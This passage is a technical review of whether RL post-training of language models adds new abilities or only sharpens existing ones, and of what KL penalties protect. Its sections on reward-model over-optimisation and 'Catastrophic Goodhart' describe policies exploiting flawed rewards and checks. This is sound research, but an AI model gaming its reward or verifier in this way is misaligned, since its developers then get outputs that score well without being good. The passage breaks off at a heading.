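RL learns from answers the model samples, so it may do little more than make the initial policy's better answers more frequent. Researchers argued about this in 2019 for machine translation, and again in 2025 for models that solve mathematics and coding problems.

### An early dispute in machine translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, simulated the last layer of a translation model, which chooses one token from a vocabulary of 30,715. They took the starting probabilities from a pretrained model. One target token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens earned 1, and the rest earned 0. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the target the most likely token only if it had started as the second most likely. If it had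 started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps.

Real translation often needed larger corrections than that. In about half the cases where the pretrained model didn't rank the reference token first, it ranked that token fourth or lower. RL still raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 30.31 to 30.73. But BLEU rose almost as much, to 30.72, when the team gave every output the same reward of 1.

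A constant reward has no effect on average, but each update is based on a single sample. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, nine updates in ten raise its score slightly, and the other one lowers it by nine times as much. Most updates therefore concentrate the distribution further, whatever the reward. Choshen and colleagues suspected that this effect explained at least part of the improvement.

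Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the reward mattered when the model had something to learn from it. On text like the pretraining data, RL raised BLEU by at most about half a point. On text from a different domain, it raised BLEU from 20.4 to as much as 24.9 with one sample per sentence and 27.1 with five, while a constant reward brought no improvement. Sampling at a higher temperature also moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks. They agreed that all of these methods would fail from a random start.

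These were small models with rewards for word overlap, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. However, in the chess study described earlier, RL similarly lifted some correct moves from below 5% into the top three.

### Base models catch up when both can try many times

The current dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt. As the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

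One experiment tracked Qwen2.5-7B through a long GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives scores in percent on these problems and on new ones from the same collection.

| RL steps | Training, pass@1 | Training, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
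| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 on new problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Not every RL algorithm showed the early loss. In a comparison of six, including the 150-step GRPO run, three had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the new problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of the same 23. In a sample of coding problems, the RL-trained model failed to solve four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model hadn't.

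They then measured how well the base model predicted the RL-trained model's answers to two AIME problems. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was about as low on these answers as on its own most likely answers. This suggests that RL hadn't introduced an unfamiliar style of reasoning, but perplexity can stay low even when a few tokens are very unlikely. Suppose the base model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of 1.11. If three of those tokens had a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity would rise only to 1.13, but the base model would produce all three just once in a billion tries.

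By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that such distillation can add new reasoning patterns, while current RL methods stay within what the base model can already do.

### What a pass@k comparison can establish

Suppose a base model solves a problem with probability 0.001 on each attempt. If it gets 256 attempts, all of them fail 77% of the time, so the problem usually counts as unsolvable. If RL raises the probability to 0.05, the problem almost always counts as solved. A comparison at k = 256 can't distinguish improving a rare skill in this way from adding one that the base model lacked entirely.

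*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts, which avoids having to choose a k. But a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained model would eventually produce a correct answer. The definition is useful only if the sampling method gives some answers zero probability.

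Yue and colleagues used such a method, called top-p sampling, which at each step samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens with a total probability of at least 0.95. If the right token has a probability of 0.03 and the more likely tokens add up to 0.96, the model will never choose it, however many answers it generates. RL could therefore make an answer possible or impossible by changing a token's probability only slightly.

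A model can also score well at large k by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@1024 of 64% on each problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly, and the RL-trained model for four of six. The coding results showed the same trend, and luck is unlikely to explain them because a program has to pass all of its tests.

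These comparisons can still show which model solves more problems with the same number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses that practical standard, counting the boundary as moved when the model can solve previously unsolved problems after RL with the same large sampling budget.

### How the average can hide new successes

Average pass@k can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems, if its losses on other problems outweigh those gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary RL makes this likely. Problems that a model already solves fairly often can add little more to pass@k, as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard puzzle. At k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate falls from about 198 at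 a success rate of 0.001 to about 4 × 10^(−13) at 1/8. RL still trains on problems that the model solves once in eight tries, and those updates can make rare correct answers even less likely.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes through the MATH training problems, with eight samples per problem. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, problems with seven or eight correct samples received 64% of the training weight, up from 16%.

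Some problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable. These counts partly reflect chance, because a model with a constant success rate of 0.001 on a problem can fail every attempt in one set of 256 and succeed in the next.

An intervention by Chen and colleagues gives stronger evidence. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These updates could only lower the probability of those wrong answers, leaving more for others. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate.

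A single success in eight samples is a noisy sign that a problem needs no more training. If the model solves a problem with probability 0.01 per sample, a group of eight contains a success about 8% of the time, but pass@256 is only 92%. The general point still holds for problems that the model solves regularly.

### New abilities from longer training and combined skills

Some researchers reply that earlier RL runs were too short. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that periodically reset the reference policy used in the KL penalty. Performance improved by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These figures don't show whether the original model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites another study of long runs, ProRL, which found that the boundary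 of what the model could solve kept expanding on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others.

Controlled tasks provide a clearer test, because researchers know which skills the model has already learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that models that already know individual transformations of text strings can learn through RL to combine them, and they count the combination as a new skill. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model pretrained only on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules. After RL with a reward for the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. SFT on the model's own correct answers improved performance at first, but then stopped helping.

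Other experiments found a stricter limit. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL improved performance on chains of three to five parts when SFT had included some two-part chains, but not when it had included only the individual problems, even though the model had all the skills it needed. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL strengthened separate mathematical skills but seldom enabled models to combine them. In most settings, accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

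A model can solve new problems by using its old skills better. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of solving a problem shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If RL on short problems raises a model's chance of getting each step right from 0.6 to 0.9, its chance of solving a problem with ten independent steps rises from about 0.006 to 0.35.

| Steps in the solution | Success rate before | Success rate after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
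|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The model solves many of the three-step problems during RL. If the improvement carries over to the twenty-step problems, the model can also solve some of those, even though it almost never did before. RL would then have expanded the range of problems the model can solve only by making good choices more frequent at each step. This is compatible with the earlier lower bound on sampling under poor coverage, which concerns a single prompt with no easier problems to learn from.

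The calculation assumes that the model can already link the steps. If it never links them, improving the individual steps won't help, which may be why the two-part examples mattered so much in *Select and Improve*.

### Which pretraining formats does RL amplify?

It is hard to trace a model's behaviour after RL back to its pretraining data when developers don't disclose that data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. The corpus combined mathematical documents with up to three sets of worked problems. Two of them, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, present solutions as code, each in a recognisable style, and the third, OpenMathInstruct2, uses ordinary language, so the researchers could tell which set each answer resembled.

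After one pass through the grade-school problems used for RL, a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets wrote almost only TinyGSM-style code. Its pass@1 rose most during this change, while its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training. Losing formats may lower pass@k because a model can sometimes solve a problem in one format when it would fail in another.

RL didn't always converge on the format that was most common initially. In one model, 62% of the initial answers followed OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% followed TinyGSM, but RL settled on TinyGSM. The policy gradient can produce this result when the less common format is correct more often. For example, if TinyGSM answers are correct 30% of the time, OpenMathInstruct1 answers 10% of the time, and the remaining answers never, the average reward is 0.146. By the earlier formula, the push is then +0.043 for TinyGSM and −0.029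 for OpenMathInstruct1.

This account doesn't explain every run. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, each format's initial share stayed similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but RL settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format and final accuracy was lower. Accuracy within each format also changes during RL, so the extra pretraining may have made the OpenMathInstruct1 format faster to improve. The outcome also depended on scale. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three sets ended up answering mostly in ordinary language, its least common format at the start.

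RL did more than select a format. After RL on grade-school problems, a 1-billion-parameter model whose only set of worked problems was TinyGSM improved its pass@1 on the harder MATH-500 problems from 4.8% to 9.6%.

The evidence on whether a KL penalty prevents the loss of variety is mixed. In *Echo Chamber*, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some answers in another format and kept pass@64 stable, with similar pass@1. Yue and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 gave a much lower pass@128 than no penalty.

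### RL from checkpoints throughout pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues asked whether RL's effect depends on the training that precedes it. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematical, and saved checkpoints throughout. They then compared RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL, starting from each checkpoint. All three methods used the same questions, and every run continued until its results levelled off.

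RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL without prior SFT beat SFT alone and matched SFT followed by RL, although it used no written solutions.

Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL led to large improvements with some random seeds and almost none with others. The companion page, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), explains that the team ran four seeds for the early checkpoints and reported the best one. The 18% therefore shows what RL can achieve at 4 billion tokens, but a typical run may do much worse. Training reward did not distinguish a good run from a bad one. It rose almost identically in both, but the bad run's reward on held-out problems reached only the 10% available for correct formatting.

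Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. In the standard sequence, SFT raised pass@32 substantially, and RL then lowered it slightly while raising pass@1 further. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT causes the sharpening that others attributed to RL. They suggest that RL has little left to discover because SFT has already shown the model solutions to the same questions.

That conclusion is too strong. From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct RL and the standard sequence reached about the same pass@32, so they differ largely in which stage produced the gain. Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found losses at large k. The two results may differ because 32 attempts are too few to reveal those losses, or because Qwen's pretraining data already included many worked solutions.

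### More solutions, more mathematics or a larger model

SFT in these experiments normally used one solution per problem, but the dataset has about 23 for each. When SFT used all of them, SFT alone became the best method on pass@8 and pass@32, ahead of direct RL and of RL after the same SFT. Adding RL still gave the best pass@1. Varied demonstrations can therefore provide coverage that the model's own samples don't, although few tasks have so many good solutions.

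Direct RL was less successful on the harder MATH problems. It improved pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 by 5% to 10%, but never caught up with SFT. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **A larger model.** A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same 50 billion tokens started with higher accuracy and ended higher, but it gained no more from RL.
- **More mathematical text.** Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining produced much larger gains from RL. Direct RL then matched SFT with one solution per problem.

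Adding text also took less compute than enlarging the model. Pretraining compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the larger model needed four times the original compute, while adding the text raised it to only 1.2 times. But the team didn't test 10 billion extra tokens of general text, so part of the benefit could come from longer pretraining. The added data also included more than a billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems, which probably helped much as SFT would.

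Sampling more answers per question during RL didn't remove the limit. On easy and hard subsets of grade-school problems, runs with 5 and 64 answers per question ended with similar pass@1 and pass@8. The model learned more from each question with 64 answers, but runs with 5 used less compute, especially on the hard subset. The hard subset included problems the model solved up to eight times in 64 attempts, so this result may not apply to problems it almost never solves.

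### Averaging SFT and RL updates

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the model could learn from demonstrations and rewards at the same time. At each step, they computed one update from SFT and one from RL, both starting from the current parameters θ, and averaged them:

θ_new = θ + ½ · (u_SFT + u_RL)

Each objective had its own optimiser. Adam scales updates using the recent size of the gradients, so if the objectives shared an optimiser, large gradients from one would shrink the steps taken for the other.

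At every checkpoint, this method had the highest pass@32 of the methods that used one solution per problem. But its pass@1 was lower than that of direct RL or SFT, so the abstract's claim that it does best across metrics is too strong. Limozin and colleagues found that mixed methods did worse than SFT followed by RL, but they compared accuracy rather than success over many attempts, so the two results are compatible.

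On six benchmarks outside mathematics, SFT lowered average performance by 4 to 8 percentage points, while direct RL and parallel averaging left it almost unchanged. The training settings may account for some of this difference, because SFT used a learning rate 40 times higher than RL did, and the RL objective included a small KL penalty.

### RL, narrow SFT or task difficulty?

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that developers should distinguish between preserving rare correct answers, making reliable ones more frequent, and discovering new ones. The evidence suggests that models fail to preserve rare correct answers and fail to discover new ones for different reasons.

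RL itself is probably the main reason models lose rare correct answers, because the losses also occur without a separate SFT stage. But they aren't inevitable. Much of the decline comes after pass@1 has nearly stopped improving, and changing which problems receive updates can reverse it. Narrow SFT can contribute by leaving RL with too few kinds of solution, but SFT on many different solutions has the opposite effect.

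Whether RL finds new answers depends more on how hard the task is for the particular model. With direct RL, the same 1-billion-parameter model matched the full pipeline on grade-school problems but did worse on competition problems. Adding mathematics to its pretraining narrowed that gap. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* likewise attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the base model already suits the task.

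The initial policy therefore limits what RL can find, but its pass@k on a hard problem is a poor measure of that limit. A model that fails hundreds of times may still learn to solve the problem if it sometimes solves shorter ones that use and combine the same steps. If it fails on those too, relevant pretraining text or varied demonstrations are more likely to help than more RL.

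## What does staying close to the initial policy protect, and what does it cost?

RL improves what the reward measures, but it can erase useful behaviour that the reward leaves out. A KL penalty limits this damage by discouraging drift from the initial policy, but it also discourages changes that developers want.

### A fixed copy of the likelihood-trained model

Early methods used likelihood training to get RL started and then let RL overwrite the result. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques and colleagues instead kept a fixed copy of the likelihood-trained network and used it throughout RL, because their rewards were incomplete. For melodies, they rewarded following rules such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. These rules cover only part of what makes a tune pleasant, so the rest had to be learned from real songs.

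The simplest way to use the fixed copy is to add its log-probability to the reward:

E_π[r(y) + β · log π₀(y)]

A KL penalty includes one more term:

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[r(y) + β · log π₀(y) − β · log π(y)]

The average of −log π(y) under π is the policy's entropy, so a KL penalty favours varied answers as well as answers that are likely under π₀. Without the entropy term, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest r + β · log π₀. In the earlier three-answer example, π₀ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only A and C earn a reward of 1. At β = 1, the totals are 0.49 for A, −1.20 for B and −1.30 for C, so the best policy gives A every time. With the full KL penalty, the best policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.74, 0.14 and 0.12.

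Jaques and colleagues tried both approaches on a small network trained on 30,000 songs. One version added the log-probability to the reward. Two others, Ψ-learning and G-learning, used the KL penalty but combined the fixed model with the new one differently.

| Measure | Likelihood only | Log-probability added | KL penalty (Ψ) | KL penalty (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repeats | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
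| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodic leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

Listeners preferred the melodies from all three versions to those from the original network. They rated the log-probability and Ψ versions about equally, and both above the G version. Leaving out the entropy term therefore did no visible harm, perhaps because the team sampled notes from the log-probability version instead of always taking the best one.

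A fourth model started from the same likelihood-trained weights but learned from the music rules alone. The fixed copy gave this model's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 38. Each step had 38 possible actions, so by this measure the model had kept almost nothing of what it learned from songs. The other three versions stayed above this level through 3 million training steps. Listeners didn't rate the reward-only melodies, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse they sounded. Average log-probability is also a crude measure of what a model retains, since the G version scored highest but still played more than a quarter of its notes out of key.

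The second experiment generated molecules as strings of characters. RL raised the share of valid molecules from 30.3% to 35.8% and made them easier to synthesise, but a standard score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although it was part of the reward. The model had learned to produce simple molecules with many carbon atoms, which easily scored well on the other rewards. The fixed copy did little to prevent this because carbon was also very common in its training data. Staying close to the initial policy protects against exploits that have a low probability under that policy, and these molecules were too probable for it to help much.

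### How much drift a higher reward needs

Suppose that the initial policy passes a check with probability p, and RL raises this to q. The drift then splits exactly into four terms:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q · D_right + (1 − q) · D_wrong

D_right is the KL divergence between the new and old policies given a right answer, and D_wrong is the same given a wrong answer. Neither can be negative, so the first two terms are the least drift possible in going from p to q. A policy achieves this minimum by scaling the probabilities of all right answers up by one factor and those of all wrong answers down by another. This is why, in the 17 × 6 example, the policy that scaled its answers in proportion drifted less than half as far as the other policy that reached 0.85.

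| Initial success rate | Least drift to reach 0.5 | To reach 0.9 | To reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.76 | 5.89 | 6.91 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 1.20 |

Besides making RL easier to start, better likelihood training can therefore produce an initial policy that reaches the same reward with much less drift. The minimum in the last column is ln(1/p). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that only the success-conditioned distribution achieves it.

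For rewards on other scales, Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a more general bound. Suppose that the rewards of the initial policy's answers are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then every policy satisfies

E_π[r] − E_π₀[r] ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π ‖ π₀))

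The proof starts from a standard inequality, E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln E_π₀[exp(f)], which holds for any function f. Taking f as t times the reward's distance from its initial average gives

t · gain ≤ KL + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the best t, √(2 · KL)/σ, gives the bound. The bound holds for any training algorithm. Doubling the largest possible gain requires four times the drift. Rewards with heavier tails allow a larger gain for the same drift.

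A 0-or-1 reward satisfies the condition with σ = ½. The bound then implies that raising the success rate from 0.3 to 0.9 takes at least 0.72 nats of KL divergence, close to the exact minimum of 0.79. For a rise from 0.01 to 0.9, the bound gives 1.58 nats, but the exact minimum is 3.82, so the general bound is much too low when success is initially rare.

### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

These bounds apply to the reward that RL optimises, which may differ from what developers want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two diverge. Human judgements would have cost too much for so many runs, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used the labels to train and validate smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised policies against a proxy and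 tracked the gold model's score.

The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the drift, they fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

RL: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, a drift of 4 nats, and returns to its starting value at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores.

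Mroueh offers an explanation for this shape. If the proxy increasingly overrates answers as the policy drifts, the bound on the true gain includes an extra term of roughly −δ · KL, where δ measures how fast the overrating grows. In terms of d, the bound is d · (√2 · σ − δ · d), which has the same form as the best-of-n curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4-judged win rates serve as the true score.

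Gao and colleagues found that the gold score in their RL runs depended only on how far the policy had drifted, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping earlier, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. RL also drifted much further than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a safe amount of drift for one method may not be safe for another.

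More recent work asks how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M comparisons are available and a share f of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, they prove that

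gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{drift, ln(1 + 2fM)})

The comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they provide no information about the rest. On average, about 2fM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, and the best of them is likely to exceed the average by only about σ · √(2 · ln(2fM)). If 2fM is 1,000, drift beyond ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 nats can't raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that 6.9-nat threshold by only 2.3 nats.

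Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the best gold score rose in line with √(ln M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than those percentages suggest. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy with RL.

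The penalty's two components seem to matter together. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes runs with an entropy bonus but no reference to the initial policy. A 2.8-billion-parameter model severely over-optimised its reward, even when limited to tiny updates, while training with a KL penalty remained stable. But a KL penalty treats all directions alike. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as controlling "how far" the policy moves, and proposes a method that instead suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable. That method reached a higher gold score than any strength of KL penalty in the paper's comparison.

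### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. A policy can then raise its average proxy reward without limit, with almost no drift from the initial policy, by giving a few vastly overrated answers slightly more often.

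For example, suppose that under the initial policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² in a heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in a light-tailed one. Suppose also that a new policy makes the error exceed t with probability 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward.

| t | New probability of such an answer | Drift, heavy tail | Drift, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
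| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the drift shrinks towards zero as t grows, and almost all the answers stay the same. Their true quality therefore hardly changes, although the proxy reward has risen by 10. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can raise average true quality without limit.

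The two open reward models tested showed little sign of heavy tails. Their scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores also found little to exploit. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would drift 13 nats from the initial policy for a reward gain of about 0.02. These results are reassuring about the two models, but future reward models may behave differently, and real errors are probably not independent of quality. A bounded reward, such as a 0-or-1 check, rules out this failure.

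Bounded rewards can still be wrong, and a KL penalty doesn't correct them. In the 17 × 6 example, answers with cancelling errors make up 13% of the answers that pass the check, and the penalised optimum keeps that share for every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which ordinary RL made answers that exploited the check less common among the accepted answers. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty kept the policy close to its initial mixture of sound and unsound answers, which was worse than the mixture training would otherwise have reached.

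### The penalty as Bayesian inference or distribution matching

The optimum of penalised RL, π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z, has the same form as Bayes' rule. The initial policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the prior odds of A over B are 2 to 1, and the reward difference of 1 multiplies them by e, to about 5.4 to 1. With a smaller β, the same reward counts as stronger evidence. This reading fits the reasoning behind *Sequence Tutor*, where the songs and the rules each held information that the other lacked.

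Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, emphasise that penalised RL can be read as matching a target distribution, because it minimises KL(π ‖ π*). Distribution matching also lets developers choose targets that no reward for single answers can express, such as having half of all generated texts mention women.

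Which policy best matches a target also depends on how we measure the mismatch. For a small β, the target is close to the success-conditioned distribution. But Dymetman argues that a real network usually can't represent this distribution exactly, and that a small β may then favour a policy with little variety. In one of his examples, three of the five possible answers are right. Policy P is right 93% of the time and keeps the three right answers in their original proportions. Policy Q is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Q scores higher than P on the KL-penalised objective only when β is below about 0.064.

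Reversing the divergence changes the result. KL(target ‖ π) averages over the right answers in the target, so it penalises a policy for giving any of them too little probability. For the success-conditioned target, it is 0.07 for P and 0.91 for Q. A very weak KL penalty therefore does not reliably prevent the loss of variety seen in many RL runs, even though the ideal optimum of the penalised objective preserves it.

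### Does drift predict forgetting?

Training a model on one task can damage its performance on others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting RL and SFT cause. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. RL used a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the RL models kept most of their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost much more.

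To find out why, they used a network small enough to train to completion many times. They first trained it to recognise items of clothing and to judge whether handwritten digits were even or odd. They then trained it further on only the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies were fully correct.

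The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task, which averages over the initial policy's answers and is the reverse of drift as defined for the KL penalty. On the digit task, KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for drift itself and 34% to 58% for measures of how much the network's weights had changed. In the language models, KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the digit-task figure of 96% as a general result.

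Further experiments suggest that the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm. On the digit task, the team calculated the fully correct labelling closest to the original network, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. On the science questions, SFT on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while training on other models' right and wrong answers behaved like ordinary SFT. RL's advantage therefore came mainly from training the model on its own samples, which keeps updates close to what the model already does.

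Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to the closest fully correct policy even without a penalty. They treat RL as alternating between two exact steps, keeping only the correct answers and fitting the policy to them. Ordinary gradient steps can instead move the policy away from the closest solution. In the three-answer example, the first gradient is 0.18 for A's score and 0.03 for C's, so A soon becomes more than six times as likely as C. RL therefore tends toward nearby solutions but is not guaranteed to reach the closest one.

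Later tests found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting:

- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with RL than with SFT, but the correlation between KL(π₀ ‖ π) and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.
- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six results for each combination of model and task.
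- *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on grade-school mathematics and found that their safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence grew.

RL can also cause severe forgetting. *CFA* (2026) trained vision-language models with RL on one task and recorded the largest drop on any other benchmark. For a 4-billion-parameter model, training on a navigation task caused a drop of only about 1%, but training on medical questions and puzzles caused drops of 25% to 39%. Both a smaller and a larger model forgot much more than the 4-billion-parameter model on the navigation task. Training on the model's own samples is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, and how much a model forgets depends on the new task as well as the method.

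A KL penalty may not add much protection either. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), removing it from two RL methods made little difference to how well models performed after learning a series of image tasks.

### Mixing in pretraining data or old successes

A KL penalty measures drift only on the prompts in the RL dataset, so a policy can stay close on those and still get worse elsewhere. OpenAI added another safeguard when it trained InstructGPT, a 2022 language model that learned from human feedback. The full objective was

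E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E_pretraining[log π(x)]

The last term is the ordinary likelihood objective on pretraining text. Each update combined the RL gradient from the model's own answers with the likelihood gradient from that text, and γ set the balance between them. This reduced the declines in performance that RL had caused on public benchmarks such as reading comprehension, and it worked better than strengthening the KL penalty. Similarly, in more recent runs by Song and colleagues, adding a little midtraining data during RL preserved general text prediction with a smaller tradeoff than a KL penalty.

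Replay can also protect abilities within the RL task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) adds a model's earlier successful answers back into GRPO training. This preserved pass@k at large k better than standard GRPO, which suggests that some of the loss in coverage occurs because the model forgets solutions it had already produced.

### The case for removing the penalty

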